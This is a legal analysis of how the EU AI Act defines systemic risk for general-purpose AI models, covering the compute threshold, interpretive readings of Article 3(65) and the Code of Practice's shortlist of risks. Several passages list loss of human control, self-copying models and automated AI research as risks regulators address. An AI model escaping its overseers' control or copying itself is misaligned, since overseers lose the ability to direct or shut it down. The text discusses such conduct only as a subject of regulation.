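# The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk and how the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice applies it

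## The models covered and the legal status of the Code

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a tool that screens job applicants. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, the large models on which other firms build their products. Every company that supplies such a model in the EU must document it. Companies behind the most advanced models have further duties because legislators thought those models posed a danger of large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk.

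The Act sets out these further duties in a few lines. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the working detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it in July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the Safety and Security chapter concerns systemic risk, so "the Code" here means that chapter, and a "signatory" is a provider that has signed it. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises the models.

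### Risk, general-purpose models and high-impact capabilities

Article 3(2) of the AI Act, as given in the European Commission's official online text, *Article 3*, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. An unlikely catastrophe can therefore be a greater risk than a likely nuisance. The article sets no rule for combining the two, no unit of severity and no minimum, so the definition of systemic risk leaves these points open too. Where the Code's appendix on risks is in doubt, signatories agree to refer to Article 3(2) and Article 3(65). The latter ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models and to harm that can spread widely.

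Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other developers can build into many different products. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, even free of charge. This applies wherever the company is based, as the European Commission confirms in its questions and answers on the Act.

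The whole scheme depends on high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The test is relative, so the bar rises each time someone releases a better model. There is no fixed list of dangerous abilities. A model that clearly met the test in 2024 might be mediocre two years later.

### How a model enters the class

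The Act's term for a model in its top tier is "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this tier if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with appropriate technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Benchmarks are slow and open to argument, so Article 51(2) also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) in total. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models, estimates that training used about twice this threshold for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about 46 times the threshold for xAI's Grok-3.

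Counting operations is attractive because a provider knows the number early. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* reprints the related recitals, which explain that a company has to set aside computing power for a large training run well in advance, so it can tell before the run ends that the model will cross the line. Notification can therefore fall due while the model is still in training.

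A provider can contest the presumption by arguing, along with its notification, that its model exceptionally does not present systemic risks, given the model's specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on the provider. If the Commission finds that the arguments are not well enough supported, the model remains classified as having systemic risk.

Designation works from the other direction and can reach models below 10^25. The Commission may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria:

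- the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training)
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used in training
- the kinds of input and output
- benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including autonomy, scalability and access to tools
- reach in the EU market, which the annex presumes at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end-users

The European Commission has written that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that run AI agents (software that carries out tasks with little supervision), though it calls its thinking on agents preliminary. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision.

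Once a model is in the class, its provider has four groups of duties under Article 55(1):

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, which includes adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave)
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources
- track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay
- maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and for the physical infrastructure it runs on

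These obligations are in addition to those that apply to every general-purpose AI provider, which the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* summarises as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

### The dispute over the threshold

The relative definition in Article 3(64) and the fixed threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations in Article 51(2) were bound to diverge. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code complained of this the day it was published, in a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under it. They thought the threshold may have suited the handful of models above it when the Act passed, but they pointed to estimates that hundreds of models would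 exceed it within a few years, many of them far from the most advanced.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a 2025 study, estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute by the end of 2028. In a separate projection, Epoch AI concluded that any threshold based on training compute must either be raised over time or cover a large number of models.

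However, the chairs counted providers, while the forecasts count models. Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models with estimated training compute of at least 10^25 FLOP. They come from 12 developers, and 19 of the models are from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This suggests the chairs' assumption was about right when they published it. More models from the same 12 companies would give the AI Office more work, but would not by themselves bring in companies the Code was not designed for.

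It is harder to say how many models the rules cover now. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, subject to trade secrets. Outside estimates are rough. Epoch AI had to infer many of its figures from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average in its own check. With an error that large, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which it estimates at 1.6 × 10^25 operations, could be below the 10^25 threshold. Epoch AI also could not confidently rule out a further 22 models that were probably under the threshold. Its list does not track which models are on sale in the EU.

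The closest thing to a census for 2026 covers all general-purpose models, not only those with systemic risk. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the Dublin research group AIAL, counted 39 published summaries of training data and judged that about 20 more were missing, excluding older models, which have until 2027 to comply. Some summaries cover a whole family of models, so the total number of models is higher than 59, but only some of them belong to the systemic-risk tier. Some tens of models therefore seems a fair guess for that tier.

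The number of providers may now exceed the chairs' range. AIAL names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi and Moonshot among the Chinese companies with recent models, and none is among Epoch AI's 12. If most of them have trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP and supply them in the EU, the total exceeds 15.

The chairs suggested several remedies: a higher threshold, a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, thresholds that consider capabilities as well as compute, and a public statement that the Commission will enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. The Commission already has the power to raise the threshold. Article 51(3) requires it to amend the thresholds by delegated act (a legal act that the Commission adopts under powers given by the legislators) when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but it has considerable discretion in deciding when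 an amendment is necessary.

In October 2025 the European Commission (2025) released six outside reports on classifying models, one of them on compute thresholds. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relays reporting by the news service MLex. By April, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

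One argument for keeping the threshold low is that a model does not become safer when a rival overtakes it. Article 3(2) defines risk in terms of harm, without reference to how a model compares with others. If the Commission raised the threshold as the frontier advanced, a model that could help someone do serious damage might leave the class even though its capabilities had not changed. The chairs would answer that the legislators chose a relative test and that the duties are too heavy for companies well behind the leaders. The wording of Article 3(64) favors the chairs' position. The legislators' choice may still have been unwise, and the designation power only partly makes up for it, because designation also depends on capabilities or impact equivalent to the frontier's.

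### What following the Code gives a provider

Signing the Code is voluntary. The benefit is that, until a harmonised standard is published, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate that they comply with the four groups of duties (Article 55(2), reprinted in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*). A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A provider that complies with one gets a stronger benefit, a presumption of conformity, as far as the standard covers the duties. Authorities must then treat the provider as compliant unless they can show otherwise.

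The Code does not create the same presumption, though some commentators say it does. The text does not support their view, and since July 2026 there has been little room for dispute. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, states in recital 41 that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Code gives signatories a recognised way to make their case, so they need not devise and defend a method of their own, but the Commission can still find that they have breached Article 55(1).

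The same regulation rewrote Article 56(6), removing the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act and give it general validity across the EU. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, taking utmost account of the opinion of the AI Board (the body of member-state representatives), and publishes the result. The Commission and the Board had already assessed the 2025 Code favourably in August 2025.

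After the amendment, Article 55(2) still mentions an "approved" code, although the approval procedure no longer exists. Recital 41 confirms that providers can rely on codes assessed as adequate, but it cites Article 54(2), a provision about authorised representatives, presumably by mistake for Article 55(2). Neither problem seems likely to disadvantage signatories.

A provider that does not sign the Code has the same duties under Article 55(1) as one that does. If it does not comply with a harmonised standard either, it must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest a gap analysis, in which the provider compares its own measures with those in the Code. The Code is therefore a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, goes a little further in *Takeaways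 for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He reads the AI Office as expecting companies to sign the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. Strictly, the Act requires compliance with the duties and leaves the method open. A company with a sound but very different method could argue this point, but it would have to explain its method from scratch.

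### The timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the Code followed in July 2025. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, during the year in between, providers already had to notify their models and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Most of the relevant providers had signed the Code, and the AI Office held technical talks with them but could not yet impose penalties. The Commission can now fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* when the power took effect. People often confuse the date the duties began with the date enforcement began. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), for instance,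 gave August 2026 as the deadline for compliance.

Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This covers most of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, so the rules currently apply mainly to newer models.

The European Union's amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, days before enforcement began. It postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems but did not change the rules on systemic risk in Articles 51, 52 and 55 and Annex XIII. In Article 3, it changed only the definition of a safety component and added two definitions of company size, so the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) still has its 2024 wording.

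## What each phrase of Article 3(65) requires

Article 3(65) sets four requirements for systemic risk, and a risk must meet all of them to qualify, however severe it is. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have "a significant impact on the Union market". That impact must come either from the models' reach or from negative effects on one of five protected interests. Finally, the risk, the impact or the effects must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", though the grammar leaves open which of the three is meant.

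Negotiators added the category late, and it first appeared in the political agreement of 8 December 2023, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, traces it to the arrival of ChatGPT and similar products, which did not fit a law that sorted AI systems by sector and use, and calls the addition hasty. That haste probably caused some of the problems with the wording, but others would arise in any definition of a danger that nobody has yet seen in full.

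### "Specific to the high-impact capabilities"

Even an enormous risk falls outside the definition if it is unrelated to the capabilities that put a model at the frontier. It is hard to say how close the link must be. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) sets out three ways to read "specific". Help with making biological weapons is a good test case for these readings, because older models also give some help of this kind.

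The legislators cannot have meant "specific" to exclude every kind of harm that weaker models also create. Recital 110, the passage of the Act's preamble that explains systemic risk, names biological risks, and older models already give some help with biological weapons. This strictest reading would also exclude cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns, leaving hardly any known danger.

On a more moderate reading, the level of risk must be specific. Because risk in the Act combines probability with severity, one can compare the risk from a frontier model with the risk from a weaker one. The risk counts if the frontier model gives a would-be attacker markedly more help, but not if both give about the same help, even where that help is dangerous. Hacker and colleagues find support for this reading in recital 110, where the legislators wrote that systemic risks increase with model capabilities.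 This implies that weaker models can pose those risks too, to a lesser degree.

Under the loosest reading, frontier models only need to have the capability, even if other models share it, so writing text or generating images would be enough. Help with biological weapons qualifies without any comparison to other models, but so do invented facts and large-scale discrimination, since both can come from the plain ability to produce text.

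Hacker and colleagues would like the law to be this open, but they conclude that the level reading prevails. One of their reasons is that Article 51 uses benchmarks and training compute to identify high-impact capabilities, and those tests would be pointless if every model that can write a paragraph passed them.

The Commission also excludes the loosest reading. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe systemic risks as "specific to the most advanced" models. Under the guidelines, a provider can show that its model poses no systemic risk by showing that it lacks high-impact capabilities, an argument that works only if weaker models lack those capabilities. The guidelines do not specify whether the difference is one of kind or of level. Their literal wording is closer to a difference in kind, but it would be odd for the Commission to apply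 a reading that leaves it almost nothing to enforce.

The chairs who led the drafting of the Code agree that the link to the frontier is essential, calling it the "core component" of the definition in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reprints. They also seem to have used the level reading in practice. The Code's wording on biological and similar weapons, reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), refers to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors. A frontier model may significantly lower a barrier that an older model had already lowered a little.

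The level reading leaves open what to compare a new model with, and neither Hacker and colleagues nor the Commission settles this. Suppose each generation of models makes a successful attack a fifth more likely than the last one did. No single model adds very much compared with its predecessor, yet after five generations an attack is about two and a half times as likely. A provider that always compares its new model with the previous one could conclude every time that the increase is insignificant. A fixed baseline, such as what a person could achieve with textbooks and a search engine, would avoid this. But Hacker and colleagues have a different comparison in mind, between more and less advanced models.

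Comparing models with weaker ones also means that a risk stops being specific to the frontier when cheaper models catch up, even though more people than ever then have access to the dangerous capability. Hacker and colleagues warn that if progress stalls, it becomes unclear which models are the most advanced.

There is also disagreement about whether to measure the risk before or after safeguards. Hacker and colleagues argue that frontier capabilities alone cannot put a model in the class, since a model with near-perfect guardrails might pose no systemic risk. The European Commission considers what the model could do without safeguards. It does not accept existing or planned safeguards as grounds for leaving the class, because it thinks such a model "still poses systemic risks". The Commission's view seems better because safeguards can fail, and if good safeguards took a model out of the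 class, its provider would no longer have a duty under Article 55 to maintain them.

The level reading gives uneven results for harms other than weapons. Hallucinations (invented facts), for example, become rarer as models improve. A study that Hacker and colleagues cite found a rate of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. A harm that is less common in the most advanced models is hard to call specific to them. Hallucinations might still qualify if a better model's mistakes are so much more convincing that people act on them more often, though Hacker and colleagues think this leaves only "a narrow road".

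The evidence on discrimination is mixed. Better training methods have reduced some explicit bias in larger models, but implicit bias seems to increase with size in the Llama and GPT families. Hacker and colleagues nevertheless count large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, partly because people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more. This part of their argument is weak, because wide use is a form of reach, which the definition mentions separately, and a popular model of middling ability would also be widely used. Their case for environmental harm is stronger on this point, because the most advanced models, especially those that reason at length before answering, consume disproportionate amounts of energy.

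### "A significant impact on the Union market"

The Union market is the EU's internal market, in which goods and services move freely between member states. A narrow reading of the phrase would limit systemic risk to economic or commercial damage. This reading has some support, because the legislators based the Act largely on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market. They also modelled much of the Act on product-safety law.

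Hacker and colleagues prefer a broad reading. In their view, law creates and limits the market, so fundamental rights are part of it and an attack on those rights affects it. The definition refers to an impact on the market "due to" negative effects on fundamental rights, which suggests that the legislators thought of the two together. Protecting fundamental rights is also an aim of the whole Act. But they concede that the wording is inconclusive, since it still requires a market impact as well as the negative effect. They want the Commission to confirm the broad reading in guidelines and the legislators to eventually delete the phrase.

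Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Digital Services Act refers to systemic risks "in the Union" and does not mention a market, but it is based on the same Treaty article as the AI Act. Palumbo infers that the two phrases may have the same scope, because large societal harms affect the internal market at least indirectly.

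The choice of reading makes no difference for the worst harms. An epidemic that someone started with a model's help would close borders and businesses, so it would affect the market on any reading. Hacker and colleagues point out that even discrimination has economic effects, since biased hiring keeps people out of jobs that suit them and biased credit scoring cuts off access to capital. The choice matters for serious harms that are hard to express in money, such as a gradual loss of trust in elections. There is good reason to doubt the narrow reading, because it would let a provider disregard such harms even though the legislators included effects on fundamental rights and on society.

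Some of the Act's negotiators have taken the broad side. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), which they sent to the Commission's vice-president that March to protest against a draft of the Code, they insisted that risks to fundamental rights and democracy "are systemic risks". The letter is useful evidence of what some negotiators intended, but they wrote it after the Act had become law, and a court would have to start from the text they agreed on.

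The word "Union" also seems to limit the definition geographically. Harm outside the EU counts only if it affects the EU market. A pandemic would do so wherever it started. If an attack disabled the power grid of one distant country, a provider could argue that the effect on the EU was not significant.

### Reach, or harm to a protected interest

The first of the two possible causes of the market impact is "their reach". "Their" is plural, so it refers to the models or their capabilities, not to the risk. In practice, reach means how many people and businesses use a model. Annex XIII uses the figure of 10,000 business users to classify models, not to measure risks.

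Taken literally, the reach alternative does not require harm to health, safety or any of the other listed interests. Some harm must still be possible, because Article 3(2) makes harm part of every risk, but it could be purely economic. For example, thousands of firms might build on the same model and all lose money when it fails. Hacker and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which one leading model's biased outputs distort hiring, lending and content moderation at once. But such a failure would have to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and an ordinary model with many customers can fail just as badly. The reach alternative therefore seems to add little by itself. In the Code, dependence on reach is only a "contributing characteristic", one of the features that inform the judgement of whether a risk is systemic.

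The other possible cause is a negative effect on one of five interests: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and "the society as a whole". Palumbo points out that the last item is so broad that this seemingly closed list is open in practice. The list does not name the environment or democracy, but both can fall under "society as a whole" or fundamental rights. The Code's statement of objectives, which cites Article 1(1) of the Act, includes democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection among the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

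These effects may be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so a provider must consider harms before they occur. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour. That definition covers AI systems rather than models, but it shows how the legislators used the phrase. The Act does not specify how far ahead a provider must look. In the Code's recitals, as reprinted by the Future of Life Institute, signatories accept the precautionary principle, under which incomplete scientific evidence does not justify ignoring a danger. They also agree to extrapolate current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. A signatory would therefore find it hard to justify dismissing a harm because the current version of its model falls just short of causing it.

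### The legislators' examples in recital 110

A recital explains the purpose of an EU law. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital does not create duties by itself. The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110*. According to the recital, systemic risks include, "but are not limited to", major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health and safety. They also include harm to democratic processes and to public and economic security, as well as the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The legislators then turned to dangers that "international approaches" had identified:

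- deliberate misuse, and loss of control over models that do not act as people intend
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for example when a model makes it easier to develop or obtain a weapon
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
- models that control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
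- harmful bias and discrimination
- disinformation and harm to privacy that threaten democratic values and human rights
- a single event that sets off a chain reaction

The same recital lists conditions that influence these risks, including a model's autonomy, its access to tools, how its provider releases it and how easily someone can remove its guardrails.

The recital's examples go well beyond weapons and commerce, which favours the broad reading of "Union market". They fit less well with the requirement that a risk be specific to the frontier, because weaker models also produce bias and false content. One way to reconcile the recital with the definition is to treat the examples as fields in which systemic risks can arise. A biased model would then count only if its frontier capabilities made the bias markedly more harmful. Supporters of the loosest reading of "specific" can reply that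 the legislators named discrimination without any such condition. The first reading is probably safer, because the article prevails over the recital where they conflict, but the second is arguable.

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), by Risto Uuk and colleagues, suggests how broad the concept becomes without the word "specific". They took the Act's definition to mean large-scale threats to entire societies or economies. Starting from 1,781 documents, they analysed 86 papers and identified 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 contributing sources. The categories range from environmental harm and structural discrimination to governance failures and loss of control.

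### "Propagated at scale across the value chain"

The value chain runs from the developer of a model, through the firms that build products on it, to the people who use those products. A flaw or a dangerous ability in the model can pass down the whole chain. The words "that can be propagated" come at the end of the definition, where they could modify the risk, the impact or the negative effects.

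If the risk must be able to propagate along the AI value chain, the requirement is easy to meet. A model's ability to help with a biological weapon passes into every product that gives access to the model, unless someone blocks it. Hacker and colleagues read the sentence this way. If the effects must propagate, the same example fits badly, because a disease spreads from person to person, not from a developer to a software firm to its customers. The Code attaches the words to the impact ("said impact can be propagated"), which has much the same drawback, because a provider could argue that, read literally, an epidemic's impact on the market does not travel along the AI value chain.

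Nobody seems to want that result, since recital 110 includes biological risks. One can avoid it by applying the words to the risk, or by reading "across the value chain" generously, so that it covers any large harm that starts from products built on the model. Applying the words to the effects would also mean that a risk based on reach would not have to propagate, because the effects belong only to the second cause of market impact. That is less strange than it sounds, since wide reach already implies wide spread.

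Because the definition uses the word "can", propagation need only be possible, so a model with few customers may qualify. Palumbo draws the same conclusion from the classification rules, which rely on capabilities and training compute as well as the number of users. A loss of control over a model that its developer has not yet released and uses only internally fits the phrase poorly, because such a model has almost no value chain. Recital 110 nevertheless says that systemic risks can arise along the entire lifecycle, and the European Commission considers that lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, long before release.

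### The missing numbers

Article 3 defines 68 terms, but not "significant" or "at scale". Article 3(65) also gives no minimum number of deaths, sum of money, number of people or countries, or probability.

The legislators could easily have put a count in Article 3(65), as they did in other definitions in the same article, according to the European Commission's online text. Under Article 3(49), an incident with an AI system is "serious" if it leads to the death of one person, though other outcomes also qualify. Under Article 3(61), one form of "widespread infringement" of EU law requires harm to the collective interests of people in at least two member states other than the one where, for example, the act took place. Another requires the same operator to break the law in a similar way in at least three member states at once.

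Recital 110 contains the only hint about scale. The chain reaction in its last example could affect "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". "Up to" marks the top of a range, so this is not a minimum, but it suggests that the legislators were thinking of something like a city or a whole field of activity, and that harm on the scale of a continent is not necessary. There is no guidance for anything smaller, so one provider could decide that "significant" begins at a hundred deaths and another that it begins at ten thousand, without either contradicting the text.

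### Comparison with financial law and the Digital Services Act

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. In EU law, the 2010 regulation on the European Systemic Risk Board defines it as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" with the potential for "serious negative consequences" for the internal market and the real economy. The central idea is a system whose parts depend on one another. Hacker and colleagues illustrate it with the bank runs of the 1930s, when local failures set off others across the system.

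Under Article 3(65), systemic risk comes from what an advanced model can do. The article does not name any system that must break down, and the harm can occur without a chain of failures. If one group made a pathogen with a model's help, that would fit the AI Act's definition much better than the definition used in finance. Conversely, if many firms used similar mid-range models for trading and all sold at the same moment, the resulting crash would be a classic systemic risk in finance but not under the AI Act, because no frontier capability was involved.

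Hacker and colleagues regard this as a basic error, since decades of research have located systemic risk in the interaction between parts, not in the properties of one part. Carey describes the same difference more neutrally. In finance the risk arises inside the system, while the risks of AI also come from how models interact with the society around them. Financial crises are well documented, and Carey considers most of the large risks from AI speculative by comparison.

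The financial definition of systemic risk sets no numerical threshold either, and its "serious" is no more exact than the "significant" in Article 3(65). But financial supervisors have comparatively explicit mandates and sets of indicators, according to earlier legal work that Hacker and colleagues summarise. The vagueness of Article 3(65) is therefore less of a problem than the fact that regulators have not yet built anything comparable around it.

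The Digital Services Act does without a definition altogether. Article 34 instead requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess four groups of risk at least once a year. These are:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being

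Palumbo reads the list as open, so a platform may have to consider other risks as well.

The list of risks in Article 34 of the Digital Services Act is easier to apply, because a platform can assess discrimination without first establishing that it is specific to advanced technology or affects a market. For example, the chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of people without their consent on the platform X. Under Article 34, this is clearly a matter of illegal content and gender-based violence. Under Article 3(65), a provider could argue that much simpler image models also produce such images, so the harm is not specific to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues conclude that the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better. However, it is no clearer than the AI Act about how large the harm must be. Its threshold of 45 million users only determines which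 companies have duties, much as the AI Act's compute threshold does for models.

The two laws also address risks that spread differently, since harm on a platform spreads among users while a model's risks pass into other firms' products. Palumbo still sees one idea behind both, large-scale harm to much the same set of interests, and finds support in recital 118 of the AI Act. Under that recital, if a very large platform has a model built into it and already manages its risks under the Digital Services Act, the authorities should presume that it also meets the corresponding duties in the AI Act. The presumption ends if significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. Help with biological weapons would probably be one such risk, since Article 34 of the Digital Services Act is mainly about what users see and share.

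### The vagueness objection and the case for open wording

Carey objects that the Act makes scientific uncertainty about AI a permanent part of the law. It defines systemic risk by reference to high-impact capabilities, and defines those by reference to the most advanced models of the day, but neither definition identifies which harms the law should prevent. Companies therefore cannot know in advance what the law requires of them. The Act also shifts the decision about which risks are systemic from the legislature to the Code's drafters and the providers, who have expertise but also a stake in the outcome. Carey expects providers to concentrate on risks they can measure with technical tests rather than more diffuse ones.

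Karathanasis (2025), in *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, finds "high-impact" and "significant impact" unclear and repetitive. He thinks the wording leaves room for confusion about where a risk comes from and how far it affects the market. He worries that a provider could exploit this in bad faith by admitting that a danger is significant but denying that it is systemic.

Article 3(65) refers to both "high-impact capabilities" and a "significant impact" on the market, but the two uses of "impact" do not duplicate each other. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities purely by comparison with the most advanced models. Providers could still exploit the word "significant", because nothing in Article 3(65) prevents them from setting a very high bar for it.

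Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* adds that the Act treats systemic risk as a settled concept when experts still dispute it, and avoids more fundamental ideas such as alignment and control. The first point is fair, but the second overlooks recital 110, which mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

The argument for open wording is that any figure set in 2023 would have rested on guesses about models that did not exist yet. An example Carey uses to show how law depends on science also supports this argument. EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets assumed that letting small fish escape would protect stocks. Scientists later questioned this, because taking the large fish removed those most likely to breed large offspring. A precise rule can be wrong, and it takes time to change. Carey accepts that detailed rules make it harder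 for regulators to adapt, and does not argue for leaving these models unregulated.

A numerical threshold would also be easy to get around. If the definition began at a thousand deaths, some providers would produce estimates of nine hundred, and the AI Office would have to dispute calculations about events that have never happened. Open wording lets the Office ask whether an assessment is reasonable. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, signatories also agree to interpret it in light of its objective, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and to read the appendix on risks in good faith where there is doubt. A signatory that set the bar for "significant" absurdly high would go against that commitment, which providers that have not signed have not made.

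These are good reasons to keep a number out of the Act itself, which the legislators can amend only slowly, but weaker reasons for having no figure anywhere. The Commission could publish an indicative scale of harm and revise it as evidence comes in. It has already published an indicative compute figure for deciding which models count as general-purpose. Its July 2025 guidelines cover the models, the providers, the open-source exemptions and compliance, but not the size of the harm.

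Legal scholars have only begun to analyze these provisions in detail. The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) introduced the first scholarly commentary on this part of the Act. Its general editor, Christoph Winter, said that many of the most consequential provisions allow more than one reasonable interpretation. The commentary started with Chapter V, which contains the rules on classification and duties but not the definitions in Article 3, and its editors planned to add other articles. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret Article 3(65). The European Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

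## How the list of four risks was chosen

The drafters of the Code had to apply Article 3(65) before any court had interpreted it. Article 56 of the AI Act calls for codes of practice to identify the type and nature of systemic risks in the EU and, where appropriate, their sources. In November 2024 the drafters listed six risks that every signatory would have to assess, and by July 2025 they had cut the list to four. They merged automated AI research into another entry and removed large-scale discrimination. Some of the people who had negotiated the Act protested the removal.

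The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the Code, and hundreds of people from industry, academia and civil society commented on it. The initial consultation drew 427 submissions, the first draft 354 and the second 336, according to the opening statement of the third draft.

### Four versions of the list

The AI Office published the first draft of the Code on 14 November 2024, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The European Commission dates the second draft to 19 December. The third followed in March 2025 and the final text on 10 July, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

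| Version | Compulsory for every signatory | Named as further possibilities | Main change from the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research and development; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Major accidents; privacy infringements and surveillance; large-scale harm to health, democracy, infrastructure, the environment, economic stability or human agency | None (first version) |
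| December 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Accidents; dependence on a few models; privacy and surveillance; child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images; other large-scale harm | Automated AI research becomes part of loss of human oversight |
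| March 2025 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Discrimination; privacy; freedom of expression; abuse material and intimate images; accidents; infrastructure; the environment; financial stability; democratic processes; illegal or false content | Discrimination leaves the compulsory list; dependence on a few models and human agency are no longer named |
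| July 2025 | The same four | Much the same, with economic security in place of financial stability | Public mental health and concentration of power join the examples |

The drafters listed six systemic risks before they had settled the criteria for choosing them. In *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024) asked readers which considerations should decide whether a risk is systemic, which risks to add, and what to do about AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Signatories "may identify further systemic risks", so providers could decide whether to go beyond the six.

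The December version, *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, introduced the heading "Selected Systemic Risks" and a set of criteria. Discrimination stayed on the list but was narrowed to illegal discrimination that arises from a model's own tendencies, for example when many organisations use the model for high-stakes automated decisions. The draft excluded deliberate misuse and the lawful exercise of free expression. It also noted that a model could pass illegal patterns on to many products built on it.

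Automated AI research lost its separate entry in the same draft. It had been listed in November because models doing AI research might greatly speed up development, with unpredictable results. In December the drafters made it an example of loss of human oversight, explaining that model capabilities "are not risks in themselves". That distinction is sensible, since being able to do research is not a harm, but the merger also narrowed the coverage. In the final text, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and it may emerge from, among other things, a model autonomously creating or improving AI. If a company's models sped up its research tenfold while its staff stayed fully in charge, that would have been a listed risk in November 2024. Under the July 2025 list, the company could say that the speed-up alone is not a specified risk. It would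 still have to consider the capability, because automating AI research remains on the Code's list of possible sources of systemic risk.

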